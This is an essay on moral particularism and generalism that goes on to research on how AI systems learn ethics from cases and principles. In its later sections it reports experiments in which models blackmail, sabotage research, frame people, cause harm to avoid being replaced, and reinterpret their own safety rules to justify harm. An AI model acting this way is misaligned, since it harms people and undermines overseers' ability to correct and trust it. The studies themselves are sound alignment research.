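Standard versions of the reason model assume that each factor always favors the same side, so a late return counts against lending in every case where it occurs. Holists deny this, but *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* still defines factors this way.

Suppose Maya's neighbor asks for the car again, and she learns that he was late last time because he stopped to take an injured cyclist to hospital. A holist would say his lateness no longer counts against lending to him. In the model it still counts, and Maya can't lend him the car just to save him a bus ride, because she has ranked a late return as a stronger reason than saving him the ride. She can add his kindness as a new factor in favor of lending, which gives the right verdict. But in the model his lateness is then merely outweighed, when it seems to have stopped mattering.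 She could instead replace "he returned it late" with "he returned it late without a good excuse", which builds the conditions into the reason, as atomists usually do.

Some versions relax the assumption slightly by starting with dimensions, which are facts that vary in degree. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) says that a dimension can favor either side. In a trade secret dispute, good security measures favor the company claiming the secret, poor ones may favor the defendant, and those in between may favor neither. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes the "switching point" at which a factor begins to apply. Telling enough outsiders about the secret favors the defendant, but telling only a few may have no effect. Horty's *The logic of precedent* (2025) also has a chapter on dimensions and magnitudes. But once a fact has produced a factor,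 that factor still favors only one side.

Dimensions can also interact. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* discusses whether someone who has gone abroad has changed their tax residence. In one precedent, an absence of 36 months with 60% of income earned abroad was enough for a change. In another, 48 months with 20% was not. So a person with 40 months and 70% has changed residence, and a person with 40 months and 15% hasn't, but the court can decide either way on 40 months and 40%. The share of income required can depend on the length of the absence, as a holist might expect. But the precedents settle the 70% and 15% cases only because a longer absence and a higher share always favor a change. If a longer absence could sometimes count against a change, neither precedent would settle a case with an absence of 40 months.

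*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* separates deciding which factors apply from deciding how to balance them. A holist could use this separation to keep part of the reason model. Maya would first judge whether her neighbor's lateness counts, and her earlier decisions would constrain only how she weighs the reasons that do count. She could then recognize that coercion can disable a promise as a reason and that a good excuse can make lateness irrelevant. But she could also avoid any precedent by deciding that an inconvenient factor doesn't count today. To prevent this, her earlier decisions would also have to limit which factors count, and the tax example achieves that only by assuming that some facts always favor the same side.

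## Predictability, accountability and special pleading

If Maya can always decide that an inconvenient factor doesn't count today, other people may find it hard to rely on her, and she may find it easy to excuse herself. These practical arguments for living by principles don't depend on whether any principle is true, so someone can reject principles as standards and still recommend them as guides. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism and generalism reports no known example of a particularist who does.

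### Gerry and Patty

Hooker (2000), in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad*, argues that a shared morality should assure people that others won't attack, rob or lie to them, or break promises to them. The law provides some of this assurance, but few people want courts to enforce promises between spouses.

Suppose you are a farmer, and Patty, another farmer you have never met, needs help with her harvest this week. She promises to help with yours next month if you help her now. Without this exchange, you will both go bankrupt. You can't take her to court if she breaks her word, and she has no reputation to lose. All you know about her is that she believes in particularism and lives by it. Gerry offers you the same deal, and you can accept only one of the two offers. He follows principles like Ross's, and you know what they are.

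Hooker's generalist, Gerry, thinks a promise always counts in favor of keeping it, unless it was obtained by coercion or deception or is a promise to do something immoral. He would break his promise to save the life or limb of a relative or friend, but not to spend the week working for Oxfam, even if that would prevent more suffering. You can't tell exactly how much danger his friend would have to be in, since a one-in-a-million risk is too small and a one-in-two risk is enough, but the threshold could be almost anywhere in between. Still, you know roughly what could lead him to break his promise. Patty, the particularist, might give her promise to help with your harvest no weight at all when the time comes. Hooker says any fact could make the difference, since she thinks any fact can be morally relevant.

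The comparison is not quite fair, because Hooker tells us what Gerry thinks about promises but not what Patty thinks. If we knew only that Gerry was a generalist, then for all we could tell he might be a utilitarian who would leave for Oxfam as soon as he could do more good there. Patty can also believe that a promise *could* give her no reason to act and still think that nearly every promise does, including the one she made to you. Hooker admits that some of his most dependable friends call themselves particularists. He suggests that they may not live by the morality they profess, but that explanation would let him discount any reliable particularist he met.

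Gerry does have one clear advantage. He can tell a stranger in a minute what would make him break his word. Patty can give examples, but she can't say that her list is complete.

Hooker uses trust only to choose between Ross's view and particularism, assuming they are equally plausible in other respects. He doesn't claim that the more trustworthy person has the truer morality. Someone who thought it was always wrong to break a promise would be even more reliable than Gerry, but Hooker finds that view too implausible to accept on those grounds.

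One might object that the effects of believing a moral view have nothing to do with whether it is true. Hooker accepts this for strange cases, such as a demon who makes the world miserable if people believe the view. But in ordinary life, he thinks, it counts against a moral view if public knowledge that it was widely accepted would make people much worse off. This assumes that morality exists partly to support mutually beneficial practices, and Hooker concedes that some particularists will reject the assumption. Dancy does reject it; according to Chappell, he denies that morality is a "social device" that people set up for a purpose. If Dancy is right, Hooker's argument shows at most that widespread belief in particularism would be bad for us, not that particularism is false.

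### Predicting good judgment

Dancy also denies that people need principles in order to be predictable. He says we can rely on people "by and large to do what is right in the circumstances", just as we can rely on them to act sensibly. You can expect other drivers to brake for a fallen tree without knowing any principles of rationality that they follow. Likewise, if Patty judges well and it is clear that she ought to help with your harvest, you can expect her to help.

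Chappell replies that Gerry is still easier to predict. When nothing conflicts with his principle about promises, he will follow it, and you don't have to work out how everything in the situation interacts. To predict Patty, you have to judge for yourself what will be right next month and assume that she will agree. Close friends can often do this, but Hooker is concerned about strangers, who are less likely to judge alike.

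But generalists lose some of this advantage when they make their principles more flexible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they often answer particularists by hedging their principles and leaving room for judgment. They then have to show that hedged principles and judgment together make people more predictable than judgment alone does.

Gerry's exception for coerced promises shows the difficulty. He made his promise because he would have gone bankrupt without your help, so next month he might decide that he had no real choice and isn't bound. Hooker anticipates this and insists that a weak bargaining position is not the same as coercion. Otherwise, people in desperate need could not make binding deals, and nobody would risk dealing with them. The rule is sensible, but it helps you only if Gerry accepts it too.

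Hooker also hopes for principles stated in concrete, descriptive terms, because people struggle to form stable expectations about what others will consider just. Many hedged principles, including Väyrynen's and Holton's, aren't stated that way. So the principles that best survive counterexamples may be the least helpful to strangers who want to know what to expect of each other.

### Holding people to account

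Darwall's argument for principles is about accountability rather than prediction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People have moral obligations only if they can hold one another accountable for meeting them.
2. They can hold one another accountable only if there are principles that they can state publicly.
3. So people have moral obligations only if there are such principles.

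The conclusion covers obligations but not all moral reasons, so Darwall can allow that reasons vary as holists say. We can also read the argument as practical advice. If people stopped trying to formulate shared principles, they would lose the valuable kind of respect they show by treating one another as entitled to an explanation. Scanlon's moral theory has a similar structure. It holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people justify themselves to one another by appealing to these principles.

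Particularists can reject step 2. Suppose Maya breaks her promise to lend her sober brother the car because she has to take a friend to hospital. When he complains, she explains how ill her friend was, and he replies that a taxi would have been just as quick. He is holding her to account, though they are arguing only about the reasons in this case and how strong they were. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy describes someone who needs medical help when I am the only person there to summon it. He thinks the situation itself has authority over me, because I can do nothing to get out of it. If I walked away, others could blame me by pointing to those facts.

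A defender of Darwall could answer that it is unfair to blame people for violating requirements they could not have known about, which is why many people object to retroactive laws. But nobody needs a published rule to know that they shouldn't abandon an injured person. The answer is more convincing when an obligation depends partly on convention. An employee may not be able to tell whether she owes her employer two weeks' notice or four, however carefully she considers her situation. Her employer can fairly blame her for giving too little only if they share some rule about it.

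### Exceptions in one's own favor

Suppose Maya has promised her brother the car for Saturday, and on Friday a friend invites her to the beach. She starts to notice that the buses are good, that he returned the car late last time and that he never thanked her. She sincerely concludes that her promise doesn't bind her this time, although she would never accept these excuses from him. This is special pleading, which is bending one's duties in one's own favor, usually without realizing it.

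Dancy distinguishes special pleading from backsliding, in which people believe an act is wrong and do it anyway. Some generalists think principles prevent backsliding by strengthening people's resolve. Dancy sees little evidence for this, and adds that people need resolve only after they have decided what is right, whether or not they used a principle to decide. He takes special pleading more seriously because it affects the decision itself. One's own act always differs in some way from a plain duty, and particularism doesn't seem to stop anyone from appealing to that difference in bad faith.

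McKeever and Ridge suggest that principles can help because people can adopt them before their interests are at stake. Maya could have decided long before Friday that she would not break promises for the sake of a nice day out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an idea of Robert Nozick's about symbolic meaning. Once Maya has told people about her principle, breaking it or adding a convenient exception can come to symbolize a lack of commitment to morality in general, so she risks more than her brother's goodwill over one weekend. George Ainslie has collected evidence that public resolutions help people stop smoking, apparently by protecting their resolve against the thought that one cigarette won't make any real difference.

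Ainslie's evidence supports only part of the argument. People who resolve to stop smoking usually know that they shouldn't have the next cigarette, so their problem is closer to backsliding than to special pleading. Maya, however, thinks she has found a real exception. If she doesn't see herself as violating her principle, the violation can't have the symbolic meaning that is supposed to deter her. People can also choose principles that suit them from the start. Someone who owns a car and never needs to borrow one may sincerely adopt strict principles about borrowing.

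Dancy's own remedy is to look again, "as hard as one can", at the reasons in the case and ask whether one is really so different from other people. He admits that this can fail, but says that principles can fail too. Generalists find his advice unrealistic, because Maya will still want to go to the beach when she looks again. She could ask a friend who has no interest in the car, which doesn't require a principle either. But when no one is available, a principle can help in a similar way, because Maya adopted it when she had no plans for Saturday. She could also have made a firm decision about this particular promise in advance, but only a general principle covers temptations she didn't foresee.

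Chappell thinks people need some rules that end deliberation, and gives the example "I won't tell lies to my own husband -- end of story". Such a rule leaves little room for special pleading because it has no exceptions to exploit. But a woman who followed it strictly could not lie to him even to keep a surprise party secret.

Particularists think this kind of inflexibility is common among people who rely on principles. McNaughton calls it a "serious vice" and says that principles are "at best useless and at worst a hindrance". He and Dancy worry that people force a complicated situation into a familiar category and then miss what is unusual about it. Generalists can't answer just by saying that people also need judgment to apply their principles, because the charge is that relying on principles distorts that judgment.

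Dancy adds that people can be firm without principles. Someone may refuse to abandon a friend because of what this friend needs now, and be as immovable as a person following a rule. If a principle is mistaken, firmness only makes things worse, since "incorrigible error is the worst of all worlds." The warning is fair, but it applies equally to a particularist who is immovably wrong about a single case.

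### Formulas and experts

Whether principles improve or worsen people's decisions is partly an empirical question. In *Rules and Principles in Moral Decision Making*, Zamzow (2015) argues against particularism using research that compares rules with expert judgment in other fields. In these studies, an expert and a formula typically use similar information to predict something, such as whether a patient will recover. The expert combines the information by judgment, which psychologists call clinical prediction. The formula combines it the same way every time, which they call mechanical prediction.

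William Grove and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of this research in 2000, covering 136 studies of health and human behavior. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinical prediction in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two methods did about equally well. A meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

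*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The figures below are average correlations between the predictions and later outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
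| Career advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| University grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic achievement | .47 | .46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organizations well and often had more information about the applicants than the formulas used. With the most cautious statistical correction, the formulas lost their advantage on two of the outcomes, but the experts did not do better on any outcome.

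The evidence about crime is similar. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that earlier reviews favored structured assessments of the risk of reoffending, but that 89% of the underlying studies had serious methodological problems. A newer meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), included only studies that directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, the tools predicted violent offending significantly better.

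Medical diagnosis is an exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded from a limited number of studies that such rules are "rarely superior to clinical judgment". The method that ruled out disease in more patients generally also missed more cases.

It is doubtful how far these results carry over to morality. Researchers can tell that the formulas do better by checking their predictions against later events, such as who did well in the job. Moral judgments have no agreed outcome to be checked against. If a rule conflicts with a thoughtful person's judgment about whether Maya's promise to a drunk man counts for anything, we can't wait a year to see which was right.

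We might get around this problem by fitting a formula to Maya's past moral judgments and using it to correct her lapses. Kuncel and colleagues report that a formula based on an expert's own past judgments usually predicts better than the expert does. Experts give the same information more weight for one applicant than for another, and these variations rarely contain any insight. But researchers know that the variations were mostly mistakes only because they could compare the experts' predictions with outcomes. A particularist will say that Maya's judgments often vary because she noticed something important.

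Holists can also accept the findings about hiring and still expect a similar formula to fail in ethics. Kuncel and colleagues explain that simple formulas work well even when their weights are somewhat wrong, unless a weight changes from positive to negative. They say that nobody has observed such a change in this research, but holists think that moral reasons do change direction. The change is unsurprisingly rare in hiring, since employers have little use for a test on which a high score is a good sign in one applicant and a bad sign in another.

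Even if the results carry over, they don't clearly favor Gerry over Patty. According to Kuncel and colleagues, people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. Gerry has principles about which considerations count, but like Ross, he has no formula for weighing them, so he combines them by judgment, as the experts in these studies do. The research therefore counts against Ross's kind of generalism as well as particularism, and supports only theories that supply a rule for combining reasons, such as utilitarianism.

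Studying the behavior that the practical arguments are about would provide more direct evidence. Researchers can count how often people keep promises to strangers, even if nobody agrees on which promises they ought to keep. To study special pleading, they could ask some people to state a principle about excuses before learning whether they will need an excuse themselves, and ask others to judge excuses only after learning this. If principles work as McKeever and Ridge suggest, the first group should make fewer exceptions for themselves that they would refuse to others.

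## What an AI system learns from moral cases

Researchers can choose the cases on which they train an AI system and decide whether to add any principles, whereas nobody can control everything that shapes a person's moral judgment. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard distinction between top-down systems, which start from an ethical theory, bottom-up systems, which learn from data, and hybrids of the two. A bottom-up system that judged new cases well might show that moral skill doesn't require principles, depending on what counts as learning a principle.

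An AI system that learns from moral cases reaches its verdicts by some finite procedure, but that procedure, like the one in a child's brain, may be far too complicated to count as a moral principle. A more interesting question is whether a short rule describes the system's verdicts, including those on cases outside its training. Whether the system can state the rule is a separate question, since it might follow a rule without being able to state it, and any rule it does state might not be the one it follows.

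### Five cases out of eight

Suppose a system has to judge whether Maya should lend her brother the car, and in each case it is given only whether she promised, whether he threatened her and whether he is drunk. Three yes-or-no features make 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possible cases. A trainer supplies verdicts on five of them.

| She promised | He threatened her | He is drunk | Trainer: should she lend it? | Short rule | Longer rule |
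|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | ? | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | ? | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | No | No |

The short rule is "lend the car if you promised and he is sober". The longer rule adds "and he didn't threaten you". Both fit all five of the trainer's verdicts, but they give different verdicts when a sober brother got the promise by threats. Each of the three open cases could go either way, so eight (2<sup>3</sup>) complete sets of verdicts fit the training data. Under one of these sets, Maya should lend the car whenever her brother is both drunk and threatening.

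More cases don't remove the problem. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible cases, and a trainer who labeled a million would still leave 48,576 unlabeled. Many sets of verdicts on those remaining cases fit the labels, so something else has to determine which set the system gives. Computer scientists call this the system's inductive bias, which comes from its design and any earlier training. A bias toward simplicity is often useful, but here it favors the short rule, which most people would think is wrong about coercion.

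Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that a child could not learn the word "right" unless right acts shared a pattern. The table shows that the child must also be disposed to pick out that pattern instead of the others that fit the same examples.

### Jack and Jill

In reply to their argument, Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. *Rules* makes a similar case by comparing morality with basketball, piano and chess, where it is very hard to write down rules that would produce a skilled player.

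The philosopher Guarini tested the suggestion on a small network in a 2013 paper, training it on 59 cases and testing it on 267 more. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description adds a motive or a consequence, such as revenge or saving many innocent people. Some cases resembled Judith Thomson's example of a person who wakes up connected to a violinist who will die if disconnected. The training verdicts permitted letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, but not killing someone for the same reason. The network's outputs matched this distinction in all 66 test cases of these two kinds.

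Guarini then examined what each feature contributed. The network classified the bare case "Jill kills Jack", which was not in its training data, as impermissible. When he replaced the action with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. He also examined the network's internal representations of all the cases. Killing and revenge generally moved a case toward the impermissible side, while self-defense and the relief of extreme suffering moved it toward the permissible side. He concluded that contributory standards describe the network well if they fix only the direction in which a feature counts and let its weight vary.

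This is evidence against an extreme holism on which "killing to escape a burden" counts only as an indivisible whole. But Dancy's holism is more moderate, since he thinks individual features contribute and their contributions can change. He would also object to testing the network on bare killing, which is a version of the isolation test he rejects. The internal representations are better evidence, because they let us compare killing with letting die against many backgrounds. But they show only that the network's verdicts had a simple structure, and the verdicts it was trained on may have had one too. If Guarini had included features that count for an action in some cases and against it in others, a network of this kind might have learned that pattern instead.

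Guarini defends a position between particularism and generalism. He allows that other features can strengthen, weaken or disable a reason, but thinks we can still have a usable standard if the list of enablers and disablers is "surveyable", meaning short enough to use in practical reasoning. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he also doubts that Dancy can explain how one case can be more similar to a second than to a third, which seems to require dimensions for comparing them.

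### From features to sentences

Guarini's network received the relevant features as input, but a language model, which learns from large amounts of text, has to find them in ordinary sentences. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on crowd workers' moral judgments. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as bad. It also rated exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong. These verdicts are sensible, and no simple rule about killing or saving children produces them all.

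But small changes in wording also affected Delphi's answers. It ranked stabbing someone "with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than stabbing someone "over a cheeseburger". That is reasonable if the cheeseburger is the weapon, but the phrase could also mean that the victim has a cheeseburger, and then it is unclear why one stabbing should be better than the other. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) grants that Delphi labels dilemmas very accurately but argues that accuracy is a poor overall measure. When he tested other models, trained on a dataset called Moral Stories, on slightly altered versions of test items (contrast sets), their performance fell substantially. A model can therefore match people's verdicts on one set of descriptions partly by relying on morally irrelevant features of the text.

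Examples often fail to separate a moral feature from a superficial one. Suppose you always choose doctors who take time to explain your options, and by coincidence they all practice family medicine. An assistant that has seen only your choices can't tell whether to recommend a surgeon who explains things well or a family doctor who doesn't.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test on this pattern. Its values include six of Ross's prima facie duties, such as fidelity and justice. In the examples, a user chooses between two options that differ in both a value and a superficial feature. For instance, the user always prefers an option that combines avoiding harm with formal language over one that combines justice with informal language. The test question then swaps the features, so the model has to predict whether the user will follow the value or the feature.

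Across nine language models, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The low rate shows a bias, but the models made no logical mistake, since both explanations fit every example. The models saw the examples only in their instructions and were not trained on them, and none of the models was newer than GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models could identify the right options when told which values were involved. The models seem to have trouble inferring the value from the choices alone, so stating it might help.

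### Showing and explaining

Developers usually train a language model first on a huge body of general text (pretraining) and then on demonstrations of the desired response to particular situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of demonstrations. Its tests placed Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and measured the average rate at which it did such things.

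| Additional training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Responses that avoid misconduct in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar responses that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

In the second and third rows, the AI in the demonstrations always does the right thing, so the action alone can't explain the difference in results. In the last two rows, the AI in the demonstrations doesn't face a dilemma of its own. The final rewrite aligned each piece of advice with the relevant part of Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

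Another weakness of demonstrations close to the test was that they taught the model how to act only in similar cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can be more effective than demonstrations alone. Their comparison more directly supports the weaker claim that including reasons helps. A particularist can accept that claim, since "this would betray somebody who trusted me" can be a reason in one case without any principle about betrayal. However, the best responses mixed case-specific reasons with general principles. In one, the AI describes itself as "explicitly opposed to deception" and also points out that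 changing certain data would falsify records. To separate their effects, researchers would have to compare responses that give only case-specific reasons with responses that also state a general principle.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories about admirable AIs, which reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted blackmail. Particularists can welcome the stories, since Nate Jackson argues that people can learn from imaginary cases without deriving principles from them. But the documents also contributed to this result, and Kutasov and colleagues don't know exactly why the stories work.

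Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, studied the effect of stated principles more directly. They first trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, in different ways. One copy's documents cited the value of affordable things, and the other's cited a fondness for American culture. They then trained both copies on identical examples of these preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transportation, and the second expressed more pro-American opinions about politics. Because the examples were identical, the explanations must have determined how each copy generalized from them.

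A further experiment applied the method to AI agents that discover they may be replaced and have a chance to prevent it by causing harm. Reading about the principles and then training on conversations that demonstrated them reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither step alone reduced it nearly as much. A rival method, which trained the models on demonstrations with written-out reasoning, reduced the rates to only 48% and 14%, but with much more training data it matched the first method on the second model.

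### Rules or judgment

Li and colleagues also compared rules with explanations. They describe a hypothesis behind Claude's constitution, which favors good values and judgment over unexplained rules. The hypothesis is that a model can work out what to do in situations a rule doesn't cover if it understands why the rule exists, but will struggle if it knows only the rule. The opposite hypothesis is that detailed rules work better because they cover more situations, and that values are too vague to constrain behavior in new ones. Rules may also make a system easier to predict, which was Hooker's main argument for moral principles among people.

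To test these hypotheses, they wrote three documents around the same five rules. One contained only the rules. The other two were equally long, and one explained the values behind the rules while the other split them into many more specific rules. Both of these led to less misconduct than the bare rules did, so each hypothesis received some support.

The explanations had a clearer advantage against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. One model did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with more specific rules, and 2% with explanations. Policy misuse resembles special pleading. It also shows that written principles, like examples, leave cases open, because someone still has to decide what a rule requires in a new situation. An extra rule can settle some of those cases, but it needs interpreting too.

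### When examples and principles conflict

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* that documents about principles can have much weaker effects. In their main experiments, a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It can follow a charter, which shares work among qualified crews and ignores cost, or choose the cheapest crews to maximize profit.

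They first had models read documents about one of these two policies, then trained every model on 8,192 examples in which both policies pick the same crew. In later cases where the policies picked different crews, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit maximized profit 92% of the time. As with the cheese, the documents determined how the models generalized from the ambiguous examples.

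Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposing policy. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second maximized profit only 46% of the time.

This apparent failure partly reflects a change in what the evidence supported after the new examples were added. For the first model, maximizing profit fitted all 8,192 examples, whereas the charter fitted only 8,028. A learner looking for one rule without exceptions should therefore switch to profit. It could keep the charter only by treating the other 164 examples as exceptions or mistakes, and nothing in the training indicated that they were either. Developers of real systems face a similar risk, since they can't easily check that every example fits their stated principles.

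The first model also kept describing and endorsing the charter in conversation about as much as before. In related experiments, models sometimes quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. Asking a system which principle it accepts is therefore not enough to learn which one guides it. We have to look at its verdicts in cases where the candidate principles would lead to different choices.

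In another experiment, the training examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading documents about the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Some of these documents contained worked examples of those two clauses. The improvement shrank in both models when general descriptions of the same length replaced the worked examples. So part of the improvement came from the cases in the documents rather than from the stated principles.

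These results may not carry over to moral values. The charter's clauses concern things like how many voyages a crew has had this year and how long it has waited since the last one. Someone who knew five of the clauses could hardly work out the other two, however well they understood the idea of sharing work fairly. But someone who understands why blackmail is wrong can probably see why framing an innocent person is wrong too. Baines and colleagues also used an artificial task and mostly ran each experiment once. They expect leading developers to have better methods, but they mention a study by OpenAI researchers in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further training, so whether the effect lasts seems to depend on details that nobody fully understands.

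### Can moral truths fill in the gaps?

How far a system can go beyond its training cases also depends on how moral truths are connected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that true things form a "relatively simple web" and that lies don't fit into it. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz agrees that such a web would help language models complete and correct what they learn. For example, a model whose training data omitted that Prague is east of Paris could infer it from the fact that Paris is west of Prague.

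Queloz doubts that morality is like this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model can fill gaps in its data by inference only so far as the truths in that area are consistent and support one another.
2. Values such as honesty and kindness are distinct, can conflict, and have no common unit of measurement.
3. So truths about values don't all fit into one consistent, connected system.
4. So models will find it harder to fill gaps in their data about values than in their data about geography.

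Queloz thinks that two conflicting moral requirements may both be real, whereas when two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false. For example, honesty may require Maya to tell a friend the truth while kindness requires her not to. She has to judge which matters more in this case, and she may still regret neglecting the other. A developer who removes such conflicts to make the training data consistent would therefore make the model's picture of morality less accurate.

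Queloz's argument from conflicting values is more convincing about verdicts than about reasons. If Ross was right that a promise always counts in favor of keeping it, a model that had learned this from a few promises could infer that a new promise counts too, even if it couldn't infer whether the promise should prevail. Conflict between values doesn't prevent this inference. An irregular form of holism, with no pattern that a model could learn, would prevent it, but Queloz's argument doesn't establish that form of holism.

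Queloz also argues that people can't hand over all the work of deciding. Even if a model reliably identified everything relevant to Maya's choice, she would still have to decide what to do in light of it. That may be so, but the same is true of advice from a wise friend, and it gives no reason to expect the model's advice to be bad.

The training experiments show that models can apply what they learn to quite different situations. For example, practice in advising users made models less likely to resort to blackmail. But nearly everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so this result is little evidence of how models would handle the hard choices that concern Queloz.

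### Useful explanations and true ones

The experiments show that an explanation can work well as training material without being correct. So even if systems learn morality better when someone explains the principles behind it, that does not show that morality rests on principles, as generalists claim. Li and colleagues gave two different explanations of the same preferences about cheese, and each explanation determined what the model trained on it learned. In the experiments with trading crews, documents about profit worked about as well as documents about the charter. The explanations worked by narrowing down the ways of extending the examples, and a false principle can do that as effectively as a true one.

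The experiments also measure success by whether a system behaves as its trainers want. A particularist about standards can agree that developers should use principles to produce that behavior. If a system learned equally well from cases alone, that would not establish particularism about standards either, since the cases might follow a principle that nobody had stated.

The results are more relevant to Dancy's claim that moral thought doesn't depend on principles, but even there the evidence is indirect. Language models are trained on a great deal of text before they are shown any demonstrations, and that text includes the Ten Commandments, Kant and parents telling their children not to lie. So when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations alone, its earlier training had already included most of the principles people have ever written down. Guarini's network was trained only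 on its cases, but it could classify only actions between two people, Jack and Jill.

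## Whether language models' moral judgments respond to context

We can test a language model's moral judgments by changing the details of a case, however the model learned to make them. A model whose verdicts never changed with the circumstances would not judge as holists think people should. But changed verdicts are not enough to show holism, because the model could still count each consideration in a fixed direction, either always for an act or always against it.

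### Measuring what one feature contributes

Suppose we ask a model whether someone should make a certain remark, describing the remark as funny in one version of the question and dull in another. The difference between the answers measures what the humor contributes in that setting, and we can repeat the comparison in other settings. The percentages in the invented results below show how often the model recommends making the remark.

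| Setting | Dull remark | Funny remark | Contribution of humor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with friends | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| The remark would offend a guest | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| The remark would humiliate a grieving colleague | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| A minute's silence | 10% | 3% | −7 points |

When the remark would offend a guest, the humor still counts in its favor, but the offense outweighs it. During the minute's silence, the humor counts against the remark, which is the kind of reversal holists expect. The zero could mean that humor gives no reason to humiliate a colleague, or that the model's confidence in its answer is so high that a weak reason makes no visible difference. We could learn more by asking the model directly whether the funny insult or the dull one would be worse.

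A reason with a fixed weight can also shift a model's judgment by different amounts in different cases. Suppose a model adds up fixed weights and turns the total *t* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>). A reason with a weight of 1 then raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%. A change in the direction of the shift is better evidence of holism, because a fixed positive weight always raises the probability under this formula.

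Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so we have to repeat each question and compare the results with those we get after edits that shouldn't matter, such as changing the day of the week. The cases should also be new, because a model has probably read many discussions of the murderer at the door, and its answer may only reproduce them. Haas and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem", according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

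Finally, researchers can't decide in advance which way a feature counts. *BayesBench* (2026) labels each detail of a story by asking which way it would push a judge who heard nothing else. This resembles the isolation test that Dancy rejects, and it gives a detail the same valence whatever else the story contains.

### Rescuing strangers and family

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice. It contains 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for the sake of some benefit. In one, a gang is holding hostages at an unknown location, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Up to three variations accompany each dilemma:

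- **Consequentialist:** killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- **Emotional:** a recording carries the hostages' terrified screams.
- **Relational:** the hostages are your family.

Most of the shifts made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that breaks the rule. On average, the consequentialist variation had the largest effect on models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the exceptions. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the dilemmas, the relational variation had the largest effect, moving judgments by 12.2 points, compared with 10.5 for the emotional variation and 8.3 for the consequentialist one.

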